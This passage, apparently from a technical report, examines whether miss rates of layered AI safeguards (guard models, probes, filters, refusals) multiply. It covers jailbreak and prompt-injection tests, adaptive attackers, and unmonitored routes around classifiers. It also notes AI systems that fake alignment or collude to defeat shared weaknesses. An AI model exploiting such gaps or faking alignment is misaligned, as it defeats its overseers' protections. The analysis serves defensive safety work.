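These factors are only indications, because none of the three studies measured missed attacks and a correlation can change with the task and the miss rate. Still, Yang's two judges fit the pattern, with a factor of 4.7 at a miss rate of 10.5%.

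*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the sizes of forecasting errors made by three companies' models on 568 questions. Events that surprise everyone raise this correlation, but they also raise it among human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

Choosing models from different families reduces the overlap without removing it. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Ghanem suggests that some correlation remains between families because competing companies typically train their models on overlapping public data.

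Kohli found a much smaller role for difficulty than Yang did. Nine independent judges would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72%, and difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of that gap. The estimates may differ partly because Kohli scored difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, while Yang scored it by how often other AI safeguards failed. A question that is easy for people but hard for every language model counts as difficult only by Yang's measure.

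Errors seem to become more alike as models improve. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2.2 points for two models coming from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 1.4 points for accuracy and 6.6 points for a shared company. They cite a study by Goel and colleagues that also found more similar mistakes among more capable models.

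This can happen even if better models don't reason more alike. As models stop making mistakes on easy questions, their remaining errors are concentrated on the hard ones. A faulty answer key would have the same effect, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Whatever the cause, replacing two safeguards with better ones will probably reduce their joint miss rate less than it reduces the product of their individual miss rates, as happened when the company upgraded the vessel's trip and relief valve.

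### Limits that follow from a proof

Some recent AI papers derive limits on the joint miss rate that allow for dependence. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) describes a system of controls for high-risk AI. It begins with two familiar limits: the upper Fréchet bound, which always holds, and the product of the individual miss rates, which holds only for independent safeguards.

Between these, Eslamimehr derives a limit for safeguards that have a common weakness. Suppose some shared condition is present in at most a fraction γ of harmful cases, and the safeguards miss independently in all the others, with miss rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. In the worst case every safeguard fails when the condition is present, so

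joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ.

Adding safeguards never brings the limit below γ, so γ is a floor like the one in the beta-factor model. Because γ is a share of all harmful cases, it corresponds to βp when the safeguards have equal miss rates p.

The proof is sound, but the limit depends on an accurate value of γ, which Eslamimehr expects developers to estimate from simulated attacks and other exercises. In Yang's data, that value varies greatly with the stack. If referrals count as catches, the joint misses of the two judges that each missed 10.5% fit a γ of about 4.8%. The rule layer and all four judges together missed only 0.36%, so whatever defeats those two judges usually does not defeat the whole stack. Using 4.8% for all five safeguards would make the limit more than ten times too high, the same mistake as applying one β to all three layers of the fouled vessel.

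Eslamimehr also gives the exact correlation formula for two layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the same formula and treats multiplying the layers' failure probabilities as the special case of zero correlation.

### A correlation factor without a derivation

Patil's calculation for CivicShield starts from four estimated probabilities that a gradually escalating attack gets past a layer: 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. Their product is 0.045%. Patil warns that several layers rely on the meaning of the text and so may fail together, and adjusts the product with the formula

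P = (product)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ.

Patil describes this as a "heuristic interpolation". ρ is an assumed value between 0 and 1, not the correlation between failures, although Patil calls it a correlation factor.

At ρ = 1 the formula gives 30%, which is too high because the stack cannot miss more often than its best layer, at 5%. Replacing the worst layer's miss rate with the best layer's in the formula corrects this. At ρ = 0.5 the corrected formula is the geometric-mean rule from the *Reactor Safety Study*, and the choice of ρ is just as arbitrary.

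| ρ | Value Patil prints | Patil's formula | Formula with the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.47% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

The printed values do not follow from the formula, and the last one exceeds the 5% limit. Both mistakes make the stack look worse than these inputs imply. But the inputs are guesses from the literature, and Patil says the results need empirical validation.

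A different formula in the same paper errs in the dangerous direction. It limits the joint miss rate using ω, the proportion of information about the input that two layers have in common. For two layers it is

joint miss rate ≤ p₁p₂ × exp(ω√(p₁p₂(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))).

Patil's upper limit on the joint miss rate cannot be correct, although Patil presents it as a consequence of an earlier result about correlation. Two identical layers that each miss 10% of cases have an ω of 1, and the formula limits their joint miss rate to about 1.1%. Their true joint miss rate is 10%, because identical layers miss the same cases.

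Patil also simulated four of the layers. On 416 harmful requests from a public benchmark, a filter based on meaning missed 29.1% and an anomaly detector missed 83.2%. Multiplying these rates gives 24.2%, but the two layers together missed 28.8%. The product is therefore too low by a factor of 1.19, close to the maximum of 1.20 possible for those miss rates. The anomaly detector caught only about one request that the filter had missed.

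The design explains much of this. Several of the anomaly detector's inputs are scores from the same language-processing model that produces the filter's scores. The two layers share this model just as the vessel's two trips share a pressure transmitter, so scoring a harmful request as harmless weakens both layers.

### Multiplying within each type of attack

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, keep the multiplication but apply it separately to each type of attack. Their stack has four kinds of protection: the model's own refusals, filters on its input and output, access controls on documents, and a second model that reads untrusted text but has no power to act. For an attacker who types harmful instructions directly, they assume that the model refuses 60% of attempts, the input filter stops 70% and the output filter stops 50%.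 The result is

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06,

compared with 0.4 for the model alone.

The other attack types show why the separation helps. Instructions hidden in a retrieved document rarely reach the input filter, and 76% of these attacks get through the model and the input filter. The output filter lowers this to 42%, and the separate reading model lowers it to 4.2%. Requests for documents the user has no right to see always pass the model and both filters. Only access control blocks them, and 2% still get through.

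Multiplying overall averages would hide these gaps. Suppose 90% of attacks are direct instructions and 10% are requests for forbidden documents, and the system has no access control. The model and the two filters have average miss rates of 46%, 37% and 55%, and the product is 9.4%. Multiplying the miss rates within each attack type, then weighting the results by each type's share of attacks, gives 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 100% = 15.4%. The same method corrects for hard and easy demands on the vessel, and in both cases it leaves out any dependence within a type.

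That remaining dependence could matter even for direct instructions. If the input and output filters' misses had a correlation of 0.4, close to what Yang and Kohli measured between models, 9.7% of attempts would get through instead of 6%.

All the detection rates are assumptions, and Darapaneni and colleagues label the results "Illustrative, not empirical". They ran a simulation with 2,000 requests of each type, and its results agreed with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the layers fail independently, because the simulation is also based on that assumption.

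They name three situations in which the multiplication fails. The same input can fool both the main model and a judge from the same model family. Two filters trained mostly on English can both fail on Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. An attack that passes from the reading model to the main model through the channel between them leaves only one layer working. They propose tests to measure the correlations that their formula leaves out.

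## Multiplying AI safeguard miss rates when an attacker adapts

Yang's test used the same harmful actions for every safeguard, but someone who wants harmful help from an AI system can reword a refused request and try again. A miss rate is an average over a set of harmful cases, so it may not hold for the cases an adaptive attacker chooses.

An attacker who finds a request that two safeguards both miss can send it every time. Nobody selects the pressure rises in a vessel this way, so if one in ten is a fast runaway, that share doesn't grow because the trip and the relief valve both handle runaways badly. Eslamimehr's upper limit on the joint miss rate includes γ, the largest share of harmful cases in which a common weakness defeats every safeguard. γ might be 2% among ordinary users, but it is close to 100% for an attacker who knows the weakness. The limit then no longer rules out nearly every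 attack succeeding, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

### Attempts, knowledge and kind of attack

Two independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts together let 1% through. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts gets past both at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A miss rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. In one test from OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

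The same report gives results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Its attacks hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27% for the previous model. The rate for a single attempt could be as low as 0.6%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable and the attempts are independent, or as high as 8.5%, if the attacks always succeed in the same few scenarios and fail in the rest. Multiplying miss rates would give a very different product depending on which figure was used.

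Miss rates also depend on what the attacker knows. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see, so their results reflect an unusually well-informed attacker.

The kind of attack can matter even more. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran different attacks against the same safeguards at the same settings. One text filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. Its miss rate was 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so multiplying by it either makes the product for the whole stack zero or leaves it unchanged.

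The reliability models of Littlewood and colleagues assume that demands come from a fixed, possibly unknown, distribution. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the comparison between AI safeguards and redundant equipment fails because of this assumption. They recommend naming the attacker alongside every estimate.

### Three joint miss rates

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that researchers can easily confuse. The quantities differ in which prompts the safeguards face, where a prompt is the exact text that an attacker sends.

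| Question | What the safeguards face |
|---|---|
| Can the same harmful requests get past each safeguard? | The same request, in a prompt tailored to each safeguard |
| Do two safeguards fail on the same input? | The same prompt |
| What gets past the assembled stack? | An attack on all the safeguards together |

The correlation formula for two layers answers only the second question, because it needs both failures recorded on the same demand.

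None of these quantities determines the others. Suppose an attacker can get all of 100 harmful requests past either of two safeguards by tailoring the prompts to that safeguard. The answer to the first question is then complete overlap. Suppose also that each safeguard catches every prompt tailored to the other, so the two never fail on the same input. These results are consistent with opposite outcomes when the attacker faces both safeguards at once. There may be no prompt that passes both, in which case the stack stops every request. Or there may be such a prompt for every request, which the attacker had no reason to look for when attacking each safeguard separately, and the stack stops none of them.

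Some safeguards also change what the next one receives, for example by adding instructions to the prompt. The order of the safeguards then affects the result.

For the vessel, the three quantities are nearly equal. Removing the relief valve does not change the pressure rise that the trip has to stop, so an engineer who tests both layers on the same demands learns roughly how the pair will perform.

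### Seven safeguards tested separately

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open model. Two checked for unusual text, a guard model classified prompts and answers as harmful or harmless, and two probes read Vicuna's internal activity. Another was an added instruction that encouraged refusals. The last took a majority vote over Vicuna's answers to slightly altered copies of the prompt. An automated attacker with information about which safeguard was in place tried 100 harmful requests, in three independent runs.

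Without safeguards, 74% of the attacks drew a harmful answer. Five of the safeguards left this rate between 72% and 75%. The majority vote lowered it to 65%, and the guard model lowered it to 3%.

The researchers then compared which requests got past each safeguard. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack against undefended Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.62, so the figures for the pairs don't by themselves show that the safeguards had weaknesses in common. Five pairs exceeded that average, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094. No pair's correlation was distinguishable from the correlation with no safeguards. The safeguards still weren't independent, since independence would mean a correlation near zero.

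Most of the correlation came from differences in how difficult the requests were. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored each request by how often it succeeded against undefended Vicuna. Holding that score constant lowered the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of it. A second statistical method gave 83%. This score, unlike Yang's, does not depend on what other safeguards missed, but it measures how readily Vicuna complies rather than how hard a harmful request is to recognise.

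The guard model let through only nine of 300 attacks, and the gap between its miss rate and those of the other safeguards limits how high their correlations can be. Its low correlations with them, 0.01 to 0.11, therefore don't show that the safeguards fail independently. For the guard model and one of the text filters, the highest possible correlation is about 0.11, which is what the researchers measured. Nearly every attack that got past the guard model must also have got past that filter.

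### The same prompts for every safeguard

For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so the outcome was always Vicuna's own answer. The correlation therefore shows that both were inactive at those settings, and is not evidence about whether their designs overlap. Two others blocked 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in any test of this kind.

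A high block rate can also mislead. On a second model, Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more often, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. Most of those prompts would have failed anyway, so the results with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965. Multiplying by the probe's miss rate of 36% would count Llama 2's own refusals as protection added by the probe.

### What got past the assembled stack

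Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked whole stacks of safeguards. They compared the results with an estimate from the separate tests, which was the share of requests that got past every safeguard when each faced its own attack. The table adds two products calculated from the rates in those separate tests.

| Stack around Vicuna | Product of separate rates | Product, counting Vicuna once | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled stack |
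|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 53% | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 55% | 74% | 67% | 75% |
| Probe and added instruction | 55% | 74% | 67% | 76% |
| Text filter and majority vote | 48% | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All six without the guard model | 14% | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the six separate rates understates the share of attacks that get past the stack by a factor of four. Each rate counts attacks that both passed the safeguard and drew a harmful answer from Vicuna. Vicuna itself stops 26% of attacks, and the product counts this resistance six times. Multiplying the PFDs of two trips that share a transmitter would be the same mistake.

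The third column removes the repetition by dividing each rate by 74% and then multiplying by 74% once. The results are much closer to the measured ones, but this is a weak test of independence because five of the six safeguards had almost no effect. The correction also fails on Llama 2, where the attack on the majority vote succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 15% against the undefended model, mostly because the attack on the majority vote had found stronger prompts.

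The estimate from the separate tests involves no multiplication, but it was still too low in every comparison with enough data to tell. For the five Vicuna stacks without the guard model, it was 7 to 10 percentage points too low. For six safeguards around Llama 2, the estimate was 1.3% and the measured figure was 6.3%. The seven-safeguard stacks let through too little for a useful comparison.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance could explain much of it. If two attacks on undefended Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only 67%. Counting only the requests where both succeed would therefore lower the measured success rate by 7 percentage points even with no safeguard, which is about the size of the gap for the pairs.

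The evidence that safeguards interact is better for harmless requests. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them, but the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Treating the refusals as independent predicts 81, which is close only because two errors nearly cancel. The prediction is too high because it ignores how much the safeguards' refusals overlap, and too low because it ignores the new refusals that appear when the safeguards are combined.

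None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Their measured miss rates were slightly higher, by up to 2.7 percentage points, which is within sampling error. A real excess would not violate the upper Fréchet bound, which applies only when both safeguards face the same prompts.

### A second attacker, and the limits of the experiment

The researchers repeated the separate tests with a different automated attacker that made about a thirtieth as many attempts. Its success rate against six of the safeguards was 46 to 68 percentage points lower than the first attacker's, as expected with so few attempts. Against the guard model, the success rate rose from 3% to 19%, only slightly below this attacker's 22% against undefended Vicuna. The added instruction, which had not helped against the first attacker, was now the best safeguard, with an attack success rate of 7%. A company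 that had tested its safeguards against only the first attacker would have relied on the guard model and probably removed the instruction.

These are small models from 2023, with about seven billion parameters. The experiment covered single prompts and one set of 100 requests, and Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim the same pattern holds for the largest models or for commercial stacks. An automated grader labelled which answers were harmful, and its label changed in 4.7% of repeated judgements. When a human reader's labels were used instead, where available, no pair was above the level for two undefended runs.

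The method also works best on weak safeguards. The attack on undefended Llama 2 succeeded on only about 15 requests in 100, and the correlation between repeated runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely for comparison. The full stack around Llama 2 let through none of 300 attacks. For a fixed mix of demands, that would put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but here the result applies only to one attacker with one budget.

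### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

The attacker could also be an AI system that pretends to have the goals its developers want and exploits weaknesses that several safeguards share. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) includes this possibility in an analysis of alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend.

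If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.0000000001. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, a billion times higher. Most of that increase, measured in orders of magnitude, appears with very little dependence. In the basic beta-factor model, a β of 1% gives 0.001, which is already ten million times the probability under independence.

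Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Safety costs more, in money or performance, than developers will pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment.
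- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Systems generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings of answers | Capability jumps, faked behaviour, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation |
| Training on an AI's ratings | The same five, and collusion |
| Training a strong model with a weaker supervisor | The same five, and collusion |
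| Debate between two AIs before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Altering internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | Faked behaviour, bad generalisation |
| Building a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Having a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then training on the results | Cost, bad generalisation |

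The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they have almost the same weaknesses, so stacking them would be a poor way to get independent layers. Debate and altering internal patterns share only one weakness, bad generalisation, which threatens every technique except the system without goals. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining those two, and suggest that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be more useful than one that fails less often.

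The analysis is theoretical, and the paper calls it exploratory. A condition counts if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so the table cannot provide a β or a joint failure probability. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the paper's discussion of splitting tasks among weaker AIs mentions faked behaviour and collusion as risks, but the summary table marks the technique as unaffected by either.

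### How two laboratories report their safeguards

Dung and Mai note that by 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both appealed in safety publications to defence in depth, the use of several redundant protections. A laboratory can use defence in depth without multiplying miss rates, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 reports rely on other kinds of evidence.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. The previous model had refused 59%. In the system card's chapter on safeguards, OpenAI warns that its jailbreak tests of the model alone cover "one layer of robustness in our safety stack", and describes separate exercises that "evaluated the model together with its safeguards". It does not multiply the 8.5% of requests that the model failed to refuse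 by a classifier's miss rate.

Those exercises found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. One measured part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Four outside companies, which could see which stage of the stack had blocked an attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Such a result is incomplete without the amount of effort, because a longer search might have found one.

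OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biological risks separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". The aim is sensible, but the chapter gives no measured correlation. Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately, and some of their programs still failed on the same inputs.

The choice of requests also affects whole-stack figures. On OpenAI's own severe biology prompts, the model alone responded safely 99.8% of the time, a miss rate of 0.2%. On a set chosen by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the model with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, a miss rate of about 17%. The two sets differ, and not every answer that SecureBio counted as a miss was equally dangerous.

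Anthropic also tests its models with their safeguards in place. Its *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of one model, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users, and states which version each test used. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". In June 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version, Fable 5, scored about the same as a weaker model on cyber tests because its cyber classifiers were so effective at passing requests to that model.

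Anthropic has proposed rating a jailbreak's severity by how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily someone can discover it. The scale doesn't use a miss rate, which is appropriate when attackers adapt, since a published jailbreak may work nearly every time for anyone who reads about it. Assessors can also raise the rating if a jailbreak "link[s] together with other open findings" to create a materially worse combined risk, so the scale allows for joint failures by judgement instead of calculation.

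Tests of a complete stack of safeguards miss routes where some of them are absent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, a gap Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised actions by Astra likewise does not cover one of the company's programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

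A missing classifier leaves traffic unprotected, much as a shut block valve disables a relief valve, but an attacker can search for the gap. If a classifier misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks and is absent on 0.5% of traffic, the average miss rate is about 1.5%, but it is 100% for an attacker who finds the unprotected route.
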